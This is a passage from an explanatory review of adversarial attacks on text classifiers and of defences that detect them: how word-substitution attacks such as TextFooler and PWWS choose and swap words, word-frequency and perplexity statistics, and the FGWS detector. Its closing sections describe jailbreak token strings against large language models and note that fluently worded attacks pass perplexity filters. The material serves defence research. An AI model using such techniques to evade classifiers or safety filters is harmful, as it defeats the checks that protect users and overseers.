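# Statistical differences between adversarial and ordinary text, and their use in defending text classifiers

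## What is an adversarial text, and what does it mean to describe one statistically?

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, or sports and business news. An adversarial text is an input that somebody has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the same, correct label. Attack programs can produce such texts in bulk, often by replacing a few words with near-synonyms.

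The swaps tend to make adversarial texts, as a group, measurably different from clean texts, which are ordinary inputs that nobody has altered to fool the classifier. The two groups differ, for instance, in how common their words are and how fluently they read. Researchers have tried to build defences on these differences. Most of their measurements date from 2020 to 2023 and concern classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on its close relative RoBERTa.

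### The definition

Write *f* for the classifier under attack (the victim classifier), *x* for a clean text and *y* for its correct label. An altered text *x′* is adversarial if

*f*(*x*) = *y*, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, and *C*(*x*, *x′*) = 1 for every check *C* on a stated list.

This is essentially the definition in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022). Each check returns 1 if the two texts still resemble each other in some respect, such as meaning or grammar. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a single check, which requires a similarity score between *x* and *x′* to reach a minimum. The condition *f*(*x*) = *y* excludes texts that the classifier got wrong before they were changed.

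*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a very small change. A BERT classifier for film reviews correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Replacing "film" with "films" changed the label to positive.

The formula has no term for the correct label of *x′*. The checks substitute for one, on the assumption that a text that keeps its meaning also keeps its label. This is usually true, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to distinguish Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Work on images has less need for such checks, because a change to pixel values can be too small to see. Every changed word is visible, so an attack on text needs a rule for which changes count as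 harmless.

### How a substitution attack works

Attackers can misspell words, insert or delete them, or paraphrase whole sentences. The statistical literature deals mainly with substitution attacks, which are programs that replace words one after another until the classifier's label changes. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, is typical. It needs only the label and confidence that the classifier returns for each text it submits, not access to the classifier's internals.

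The program begins by ranking the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls:

influence of *w* = confidence in *y* given *x* − confidence in *y* given *x* without *w*,

with an extra term where the deletion alone flips the label. It drops function words such as "the" from the ranking. Then it takes the most influential word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, tries each in the sentence, and discards any that lower the similarity of the whole sentence too far. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attack stops there, and where several do it picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, the program keeps the replacement that hurts the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. Against a BERT classifier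 of film reviews this procedure cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words and needed about 1,100 queries per text.

Other attacks vary the parts of this scheme, above all the place where replacement words come from.

| Attack | Source of replacements | How it chooses the word to change |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet, a hand-built database of synonyms | A weighted score of each word's influence |
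| Genetic attack (2018) | Nearby word vectors, filtered by a language model | At random, favouring words with many neighbours |
| TextFooler (2019) | Nearby word vectors | Influence, measured by deleting the word |
| TF-adjusted (2020) | As TextFooler, with stricter similarity limits | As TextFooler |
| BAE (2020) | A masked language model | Influence, measured by deleting the word |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | A masked language model | Influence, measured by masking the word |

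A word vector is a list of numbers representing a word, and words with similar uses have vectors that are close together. TextFooler and the genetic attack use vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move opposites further apart. A masked language model is a network trained to fill in a missing word from its surroundings, so its suggestions, unlike those in a thesaurus, depend on the sentence. These two kinds of source probably leave different statistical patterns in the text.

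The genetic attack also searches differently from the rest. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues start with 60 altered copies of a text and score each by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Copies with better scores are more likely to become parents of the next round. The program makes each new copy by mixing two parents word by word and then replacing one more word. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, lists the same settings: 60 copies, at most 20 rounds, eight candidate words at a time, and no more than a fifth of the words changed. Alzantot and colleagues fooled an older type of film-review classifier on 97% of the texts they tried.

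In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) hide each word to measure its influence, but leave it visible when they use BERT to generate replacements, because a masked model could just as well propose "dog" if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat". BERT does not separate synonyms from opposites even when the word is visible, so for sentiment tasks they filter out opposites with a dictionary.

Morris and colleagues created TF-adjusted because human judges were on average unsure whether TextFooler's texts kept their meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences (1 means identical) and added a grammar checker. The success rate on IMDb film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. They also compared the genetic search with TextFooler's search under the same constraints. On short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% against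 91.1%, but used about forty times as many queries. TextFooler's reputation as the stronger attack therefore owed more to lenient checks than to a better search. Papers also differ on TextFooler's settings. Jin and colleagues put its minimum word similarity at 0.7, while both Morris and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues list 0.5. Success rates, and probably detection rates, depend on how the attack is configured.

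Four datasets recur in the experiments. IMDb contains film reviews with a median length of 161 words, and Yelp contains restaurant reviews with a median of 152. SST-2 contains pieces of film reviews, with a median of 16 words. Classifiers label the texts in these three datasets as positive or negative. AG News contains news items in four topics, with a median of 44 words. Yoo and colleagues report these medians. Jin and colleagues report an average of 215 words for IMDb, which is higher than the median because some reviews are very long.

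A short text provides fewer words from which to calculate any statistic, and an attack may have to change a larger share of them. When TextFooler attacked BERT, it altered 22% of the words in AG News items but 6.1% in the longer IMDb reviews. Strict attacks can also fail so often on short texts that few adversarial examples are left to study. TF-adjusted succeeded on about 80 of roughly 1,700 SST-2 texts, and Yoo and colleagues excluded that combination of attack and dataset.

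### Two samples, two distributions

Describing adversarial texts statistically means treating them as a sample from one probability distribution and clean texts as a sample from another, and asking whether the two distributions differ. The approach came to text from research on images and malware. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that the distributions must differ, because if adversarial inputs followed the distribution the classifier had learned, the classifier would label them correctly.

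The argument shows only that the distributions differ in their share of errors. A classifier with 92% accuracy on clean inputs misclassifies 8% of them and, by construction, every adversarial input. But a defender who could see which labels were wrong would not need a detector. Only experiments can show whether the two groups also differ in something a defender can measure without knowing the correct labels.

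Grosse and colleagues ran that experiment with two-sample tests, which take two sets of inputs and ask how likely so large a discrepancy would be if both came from the same distribution. Their main measure of discrepancy was the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. With *k* a function that scores how similar two inputs are, *x* and *x\** two random clean inputs, and *z* and *z\** two random suspect ones, its square is

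MMD² = average of *k*(*x*, *x\**) + average of *k*(*z*, *z\**) − 2 × average of *k*(*x*, *z*).

If the two sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel. They don't cancel exactly in finite samples, so the test resamples the data thousands of times to estimate how large a value chance alone produces. It reports a difference when the observed value would rarely occur by chance.

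The data were images of handwritten digits, features of Android apps and medical measurements; none was text. In most combinations of dataset and attack, the test flagged sets of 50 adversarial inputs in all 200 repetitions, and sometimes sets of ten were enough. One attack on digit images changed only about one pixel per image, and the test missed it even with sets of 500.

Later work on images made the result look more fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own stronger attack on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, and the test failed even with a set of 10,000 images. In *USAD* (2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues used newer versions of the test and found that an MMD test on a classifier's internal features caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of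 20. They also caution that a two-sample test responds to any shift in the data, including harmless ones. This applies equally to text, where a batch of reviews for a new kind of product could set off the test with no attacker involved.

### From groups to single texts

A defender usually has to decide about one text at a time. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that two-sample tests cannot do this, because a single input gives almost no information about the distribution it came from. They instead trained the classifier to put adversarial inputs into an additional class. The classifier detected more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets.

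Work on text mostly uses a detector, which computes a score for each text and flags the text as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold. The detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose the scores of clean texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of adversarial texts follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 1. The average score of 50 texts from either group has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The gap of 1 between the groups is seven times that, which makes it almost impossible to miss. Single texts are harder to tell apart because the two curves overlap heavily. A threshold of 1.28 limits false positives to 10% but catches only 39% of adversarial texts. The table gives the same calculation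 for other distances between the means. Its last column assumes that every text in the batch is adversarial and that the defender knows the clean distribution exactly.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | AUC | True positive rate at 10% false positives | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Batches of 50 caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 22% | 3% | 89% |
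| 1 | 76% | 39% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 75% | over 99.9% |

AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial text a more suspicious score than a random clean one; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It summarizes performance without fixing a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but also makes them look a little better than they are in use. In this example, a detector with an AUC of 92% misses almost two thirds of attacks when only 1% false positives are allowed.

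Real measurements can fall in the weak part of the table. Yoo and colleagues scored IMDb reviews by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Against TextFooler's attacks on BERT the AUC was 76.9%, and at 10% false positives the score caught 48.7% of the adversarial texts. They concluded that perplexity does separate the groups on average but is "inadequate to be used as a detector". On the same task their own detector, which uses the classifier's internal representations, caught 96.6%. (They describe the true positive rate in words that fit precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly adversarial, but the figures they print work out only if the term has its usual meaning.)

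Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Unlike the other measures, F1 depends on the proportion of adversarial texts in the test set. Yoo and colleagues' detector scored an F1 of 95.0% against TF-adjusted on IMDb with roughly equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, but 73.7% with about nine clean texts to each adversarial one. Its AUC and true positive rate barely changed. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without that ratio, and attacks may be far rarer in practice than one text in ten.

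### Detecting, correcting, training

A defender can use a statistical difference in three ways, each with different requirements. Detection requires a difference large enough to tell whether a single text is adversarial, but it does not require finding the text's correct label. Detection alone is sometimes enough. A company that mines reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from labelling a manipulated review correctly, since the review does not come from the people it wants to hear from. Yoo and colleagues recommend discarding such texts.

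The goal of correction is to recover the right label, typically by editing the text before it is classified, for instance by replacing suspicious words. The usual measure is restored accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on adversarial texts after the edit. Some false alarms are acceptable, because a needless edit to a clean text does no harm as long as the classifier still gives it the same label.

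Robust training uses the difference in advance, by changing what the classifier learns so that the typical alterations no longer change its label. It doesn't require deciding whether each text is adversarial. But according to Yoo and colleagues, adversarial training, in which developers add attacked texts to the training data, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. They therefore suggest another use for a competent detector, which could send suspected attacks to a hardened classifier and leave clean texts with the original one.

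## Do attacks replace common words with rarer ones, and does that expose them?

Substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues measured this tendency for four attacks and used it to build a detector (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2021).

They attacked RoBERTa and two older kinds of classifier, a convolutional network (CNN), which picks out short runs of words, and an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. For each classifier, they used 2,000 IMDb reviews and the 1,821 test texts of SST-2. The four attacks were PWWS, the genetic attack and two baselines. Both baselines pick words at random. The random baseline replaces each word with a random synonym from WordNet, while the prioritized baseline uses the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

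### The size of the gap

For every swap, Mozes and colleagues looked up how often the old word and the new one occur in the classifier's training data. In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2020, Mozes and colleagues define the log frequency of a word *w* as

φ(*w*) = ln(1 + number of times *w* occurs in the training data).

A word that never occurs there gets 0, and a difference of 1 means that one word is about 2.7 times as common as the other. These are the averages for the attacks on RoBERTa:

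| Dataset and attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | Cohen's *d* | Substitutes that occur in the training data | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb, prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2, random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
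| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

When PWWS attacked IMDb reviews, the average log frequency fell from 6.9 to 4.4, or from roughly 1,000 occurrences to roughly 80 for a typical word. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large, so every gap in the first *d* column is large.

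The second *d* column leaves out substitutes that never occur in the training data. This changes little on IMDb, but on SST-2 it removes more than half of the gap. For PWWS, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the drop in frequency shrinks from nearly sevenfold to about twofold. SST-2 has only 13,845 different words, against 64,824 for IMDb, so a thesaurus easily produces a word that SST-2 lacks. Many of the missing words probably appear in the much larger body of text on which RoBERTa was first trained, so they may not be new to it.

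The paper also gives Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit the hypothesis that the old and new words differ in frequency than the hypothesis that they do not. A factor above 100 counts as extreme evidence. All the paper's factors exceed 10 to the power of 55, and the random baseline's on IMDb exceeds 10 to the power of 12,138. They are this large because there are so many swaps to compare. They rule out chance, but *d* is a better measure of the size of the gap.

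The CNN and the LSTM gave similar results, with *d* between 1.0 and 2.0 when all substitutes count.

### Why the substitutes are rarer

The random baseline has the largest frequency gap in the table, yet it rarely fools a classifier. RoBERTa still labelled 87.3% of the IMDb reviews correctly after random swaps, compared with 41.0% after PWWS. A drop in word frequency is therefore not a sign that the classifier has gone wrong.

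A simpler explanation is that common words make up most of any text, while a synonym list has one entry for each word, however rare. Suppose one of two synonyms occurs 900 times in a body of text and the other 90 times. There are then ten chances to replace the common word with the rare one for every chance to do the reverse. If the list also contains synonyms that occur nine times and once, and a program replaces a random occurrence of any of the four with a random other member of the list, the new word will be rarer 96% of the time. The average log frequency falls from 6.6 to 2.6. This calculation does not involve a classifier. The example is invented, and the explanation is an inference that Mozes and colleagues did not set out to test, but several of their measurements bear on it.

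One comes from the 2020 version, which has BERT as a victim in place of RoBERTa and also lists the average log frequency of all the words that each attack was allowed to replace. For PWWS on IMDb that average was 6.5. The words that PWWS did replace averaged 6.9, and the substitutes 4.6. The attack chose fairly ordinary words, in other words, and most of the gap comes from what it put in their place. (The random baseline's gap in this version was 6.6 against 4.1, about the same as PWWS's and smaller than the genetic attack's. Its rules there limited it to certain parts of speech. The published version probably had looser rules, since its random baseline replaced more common words, so the baseline's first place in the table shouldn't carry much weight.)

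The two baselines make a cleaner comparison because they pick which words to replace in the same way and differ only in that the prioritized one chooses synonyms by their effect on the classifier. If rare words were especially good at fooling classifiers, the prioritized baseline should choose rarer substitutes than the random one. Against RoBERTa, its substitutes were no rarer, averaging 3.6 on IMDb compared with 3.4 for random ones, and both averaged 2.1 on SST-2. Against the LSTM on IMDb, they were rarer, averaging 2.8 compared with 3.5. The LSTM therefore seems to have been especially vulnerable to rare words, which added to the frequency gap, but for RoBERTa the synonym list alone can explain the gap.

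Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) found similar evidence in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, which measured the gap again for attacks on a RoBERTa classifier of IMDb reviews. The gap was 2.5 for TextFooler, 2.4 for SememePSO (an attack that takes its replacements from a database of word meanings), 2.0 for BAE and 1.5 for the genetic attack. It was only 0.6 for adversarial texts that people wrote by hand. When the paper separated attacks that flipped the label from attacks that failed, TextFooler's gap was 2.5 in both groups and the genetic attack's was 1.4 and 1.5. The gap differed significantly between attack methods, but not between successful and failed attempts.

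The genetic attack's gap was 2.8 in the 2021 paper, which used the same dataset and type of classifier. The 2022 figure may be so much lower because that paper kept only texts whose sentiment, according to human judges, had not changed. Swaps that preserve meaning may also involve smaller differences in word frequency.

Choosing rarer words can still help an attack fool a classifier. In the 2020 version, Mozes and colleagues tried an attack that picks words at random and replaces each with its least frequent near-synonym. It fooled BERT on 17.2% of IMDb reviews, compared with 5.4% when the synonyms were chosen at random. When the attack kept only swaps that lowered the classifier's confidence, its success rate rose to 54.6%. The prioritized baseline, which ignores frequency, reached 71.5%. The attacks used somewhat different synonym lists, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but choosing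 swaps by their effect on the classifier evidently helps an attacker far more than choosing rare words.

Recent tests give mixed results on how much rare words still affect language models. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that models did much worse on its language tests with rare words than with frequent ones. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) rewrote a set of grammar tests with progressively rarer words, and large language models' performance on grammatical agreement held steady or sometimes improved. Neither paper studies attacks, and nobody appears to have repeated the frequency measurement with a large language model as the victim classifier.

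### Rare pairs of words

A substitute can be common in itself and still form an unusual phrase with its neighbours. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, therefore counted runs of consecutive words as well as single ones. They define the *n*-word frequency of a text as

Φₙ is the average number of times that each run of *n* consecutive words in the text occurs in the training data.

In one example, an attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning" in a film review. "Stunning" is the more common word, with 22 occurrences to 6 for "impressed". But the pairs that "impressed" formed with the words before and after it occurred once and four times in the training data, while the pairs that "stunning" forms with those words never occur there.

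The experiments ran six attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic attack, against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on IMDb and AG News. They tested whether each adversarial text had a lower Φₙ than its original.

| Length of run | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

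Word pairs give the most consistent result. With longer runs of words, the frequency often stays the same, on average in 97% of those cases because neither the old run nor the new one occurs in the training data.

These percentages would be more informative next to the same figures for random synonyms, which Lu and colleagues do not give. If the explanation above is right, random swaps would also mostly lower the frequency of single words. The effect should be at least as strong for pairs, since writers pick words that go together and most other combinations never appear in a given training set. Lu and colleagues come close to making this point when they remark that, for long runs of words, almost any substitution counts as a decrease.

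They do offer separate evidence that rare wording lowers classifiers' confidence. They used random substitution to make two altered copies of each IMDb test review, one with a lower Φₙ than the original and one with a higher Φₙ. A CNN was less confident in the correct label for the lower-Φₙ copies than for clean reviews, and about as confident for the higher-Φₙ copies. They attribute this weakness to thin training data, which is plausible for a CNN, but replacing a common word with an obscure one may also damage a review's meaning more than the reverse.

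Attacks do not always replace common words with rarer ones. *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (2019) reports that the adversarial words it examined were slightly more frequent than the human ones. For example, an adversarial text would use "responses" (19 million occurrences) where the human author had written "reactions" (7 million). The paper attributes this to the tendency of machine-generated text to use "safe words" that are common in many contexts. The paper also took its counts from a huge collection of web pages rather than a classifier's training data, so a word's rank could differ. But the attack program presumably matters more, because one that tends to choose safe words is unlikely to produce words like "odoriferous".

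### From the gap to a detector

All these measurements compare a new word with the one it replaced, but a defender sees only the new word. Ordinary reviews also contain rare words, such as names, slang and technical terms, so flagging every text with an unusual word would cause frequent false alarms.

Mozes and colleagues get round this by undoing the supposed attack and watching what happens. Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions or FGWS, takes an incoming text *t* through four steps:

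1. It collects every word in *t* whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words it assembles a set of candidates, made up of the word's synonyms in WordNet and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public collection of word vectors. The number of neighbours is six for IMDb and eight for SST-2, to match the average number of WordNet synonyms.
3. It picks the candidate that is most frequent in the training data and swaps it in, provided that it is more frequent than the word already there. The result is an edited text *t′*.
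4. It runs the victim classifier on both texts. If *y* is the label that the classifier gives to *t*, FGWS flags *t* as adversarial when

confidence in *y* given *t* − confidence in *y* given *t′* > γ.

FGWS uses word frequency only to choose which words to replace. It flags a text if the replacements lower the classifier's confidence enough. It can therefore replace many words in a clean text full of rare ones without flagging it, as long as the classifier remains confident in its original label.

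The paper illustrates the method with a line from SST-2, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", which turned the label negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS found that both new words were below its frequency threshold and replaced them with "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa again labelled the line positive with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence in the negative label fell from 56.3% to about 0.1%, so FGWS flags the text at any γ below about 0.56.

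Synonym swaps often seem to use a word in the wrong sense. "Odoriferous", for example, is a synonym of "sweet" only in the sense of smelling sweet. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked human raters to score, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a swap preserved the meaning. PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 when the raters saw only the two words and 2.70 when they also saw the surrounding text. The researchers explain that WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word in a sense that doesn't fit the context. Such synonyms are probably often rare words too, which would make this kind of attack easier for FGWS to undo.

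FGWS can restore the original prediction without recovering the original word. When the genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", RoBERTa's prediction switched from negative to positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the prediction returned to negative with 91.3% confidence.

FGWS raised a false alarm on one clean SST-2 text because its substitutions flipped RoBERTa's label from negative to positive. The text mentions a Tony Hawk skating video and techno music. Among other changes, FGWS replaced "Tony Hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "techno" with "music". GloVe places first names near one another, so FGWS can substitute one for another.

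FGWS missed an attack in which the genetic program changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings" in an IMDb review. "Old" occurs about 3,070 times in the training data and "ancient" about 160 times, a larger drop than in the average PWWS swap. FGWS left the review unchanged, either because "ancient" was still above the frequency threshold or because none of its candidate replacements was more common. FGWS can therefore miss a swap that greatly reduces word frequency if the new word is still common enough to stay above the threshold.

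### How well FGWS detects attacks

Mozes and colleagues tested detection by drawing equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts 10,000 times and averaging the results. The averages for RoBERTa follow.

| Dataset and attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 83.5% | 9.3% | 86.6% |
| IMDb, prioritized | 92.0% | 9.3% | 91.4% |
| IMDb, genetic | 81.5% | 9.3% | 85.4% |
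| IMDb, PWWS | 76.4% | 9.3% | 82.3% |
| SST-2, random | 61.3% | 11.4% | 71.0% |
| SST-2, prioritized | 74.7% | 11.4% | 80.3% |
| SST-2, genetic | 57.0% | 11.4% | 67.7% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 65.6% | 11.4% | 74.2% |

The best of these figures, the F1 of 91.4% given in the abstract, is for the prioritized baseline, which the authors also used to tune the detector. FGWS did less well against the two published attacks. On the short texts of SST-2, it missed 43% of the genetic attack's adversarial texts and flagged 11.4% of clean ones. It still had a higher F1 than DISP, an earlier detector built from two BERT models, in most comparisons, and FGWS's edits restored many of the correct labels.

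Tuning FGWS requires some adversarial texts. To set δ, Mozes and colleagues ran the prioritized baseline on a separate validation set and tried eleven values, one at every tenth percentile of the log frequencies in the training data. They then set γ so that FGWS would flag no more than 10% of the clean validation texts, which is why the false positive rates on the test data are near 10%. They assume that a defender has access to the two baseline attacks, which is a mild assumption because a program that tries WordNet synonyms is easy to write. Their published code includes the script that tunes δ.

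In the 2020 version, detection on the validation sets generally improved as δ rose, but it became markedly worse at the highest setting, where FGWS can replace even the most common words. The detector therefore works best when it replaces many moderately common words as well as rare ones. But raising δ also tended to lower accuracy on clean examples from SST-2, whose texts are short. With the published version's settings, running clean texts through FGWS lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 1.8 to 2.9 points. On IMDb, accuracy changed by at most one point, and it rose for the LSTM.

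To find out how much the frequency rule contributes, Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with a cruder method, naive word substitution. It replaces only words that never occur in the training data, and it picks a random related word instead of the most frequent one. On the CNN and the LSTM, FGWS had the higher F1 in 14 of 16 comparisons. The margin was widest on IMDb, where the naive method reached 37.9% against the genetic attack on the CNN and FGWS reached 83.5%. The naive method won twice, both times on SST-2 against random synonyms. This fits the frequency measurements, since most of the SST-2 gap comes from words missing from the training data, and a method that replaces only those can perform nearly as well as FGWS. On IMDb, most substitutes do occur in the training data, though rarely, so the naive method doesn't replace them.

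FGWS detects far fewer adversarial texts when the limit on false positives is stricter. With γ set to allow a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%, it caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of adversarial texts on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit. The authors consider this a useful fraction. In the 2020 results for BERT on SST-2, the AUC was between 85% and 89% for the four attacks. With a 10% false-positive rate allowed on the validation set, FGWS flagged about 8% of clean texts and caught 53% to 63% of adversarial ones. With 5% allowed, it caught only 21% to 25%.

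FGWS also depends on substitutes being rarer than the words they replace. In the 2022 measurements, BAE's substitutes were less frequent by 2.0 on average, but with a standard deviation of 4.0, so many must have been more common than the original words, which makes them harder for FGWS to detect. When Mozes and colleagues restricted their attacks to equally frequent substitutes, the attacks were considerably weaker in preliminary tests.

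More recent work uses FGWS mainly as a baseline or looks for other clues. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares its detector with FGWS and notes that FGWS suits only attacks that replace whole words. A misspelled word would usually be rare enough for FGWS to try to replace it, but GloVe and WordNet will seldom have a useful entry for it. *RTD-Guard* (2026) instead looks for words that do not fit their context, however common they are.

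## Do substituted words look out of place to a language model?

A language model assigns each word a probability that depends on the words around it, so it can measure how odd "ancient" is in "the same ancient killings". Word frequency can't show this because it ignores the rest of the sentence. Averaging the model's probabilities over a whole text detects substitution attacks poorly. Tests that examine one word at a time do much better, although part of their success comes from measuring how the victim classifier's output changes when words are removed.

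### The perplexity of a whole text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition of perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ given *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) ).

P is the probability that the model assigns to a token given all the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

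Because the formula averages over all *n* tokens, one odd word counts for less in a longer text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, while "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045. If each sentence counts as four tokens, the misspelled word is about 3,400 times less probable than "good". The same error would raise the perplexity of a 16-word text by 66%, but that of a 161-word text by only 5%. These figures are rough because GPT-2 may split "goodd" into two tokens. The paper also gives a perplexity of 237 for "This film is bad". An ordinary change of opinion therefore raises perplexity by 74%, far more than the misspelling would in a long review.

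Attacks usually change more than one word of a long review, so their effect on perplexity depends on the share of words changed. If each swap made a word 150 times less probable, TextFooler's changes would multiply perplexity by about 1.4 on IMDb, where it altered 6.1% of the words, and by 3 on AG News, where it altered 22%.

Yoo and colleagues used GPT-2's perplexity to detect four attacks on BERT. The table gives the AUC, with the true positive rate at 10% false positives in brackets.

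| Attack | IMDb | Yelp | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 76.9% (48.7%) | 76.6% (40.2%) | 91.0% (75.7%) | 73.1% (31.7%) |
| PWWS | 71.7% (37.8%) | 74.2% (36.2%) | 89.5% (70.8%) | 73.4% (29.2%) |
| TF-adjusted | 67.9% (24.5%) | 63.1% (16.3%) | 73.3% (32.8%) | too few texts |
| BAE | 67.3% (27.0%) | 65.2% (16.3%) | 73.0% (31.2%) | 67.0% (22.2%) |

The high figures for TextFooler on AG News fit the calculation above. SST-2 texts are even shorter, yet perplexity works no better on them than on IMDb reviews. This is probably because an average over 16 words varies widely between clean texts, as the sentences about the good and the bad film illustrate.

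Misspellings are not always easier to detect by perplexity. When Yoo and colleagues tried an attack that alters characters in IMDb reviews, perplexity reached an AUC of only 55.0% for BERT and 64.0% for RoBERTa. The attack probably changed few words per review.

Perplexity is least effective at detecting BAE and TF-adjusted. BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model, so they are usually probable in context. GPT-2 is a different model and reads only from left to right, but words that are probable under one language model tend to be probable under another. BAE therefore favours words that a perplexity detector treats as ordinary. The AUC is still above 50%, perhaps because BAE chooses among the suggestions by their effect on the classifier, and the most damaging suggestion may not be the most probable.

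The source of the words cannot be the whole explanation, because TF-adjusted uses the same word vectors as TextFooler, yet perplexity detects it about as badly as it detects BAE. BAE and TF-adjusted both have strict limits. Yoo and colleagues list a minimum sentence similarity of 0.94 for BAE and 0.98 for TF-adjusted, compared with 0.84 for TextFooler. The stricter attacks also succeed less often. BAE flipped the label of 14% of AG News items, while TextFooler flipped 81%, and the items that BAE did flip probably needed few changes. Fewer changes raise perplexity less, wherever the new words come from. Separating the two explanations would require running BAE and TextFooler under the same limits and comparing texts with equal numbers of swaps.

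### Perplexity filters on prompts

Perplexity is more useful when an attack produces gibberish. Some attacks on large language models search automatically for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and these strings are often unreadable. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that lets a prompt through only if its log perplexity is below a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas proposed a perplexity filter in the same year. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes such filters as appealing because legitimate prompts rarely have high perplexity, so there should be few false alarms.

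*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without any attack, and Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed". In the tests on Gemini, Google's family of language models, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text, but fluently worded attacks tend to pass such filters.

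Jain and colleagues also tried a windowed version, which calculates perplexity over one short stretch of the prompt at a time, so a long harmless passage can no longer offset an odd string elsewhere. Substitution attacks scatter single words through otherwise ordinary text, so a detector for them needs a window of about one word.

### Testing each word

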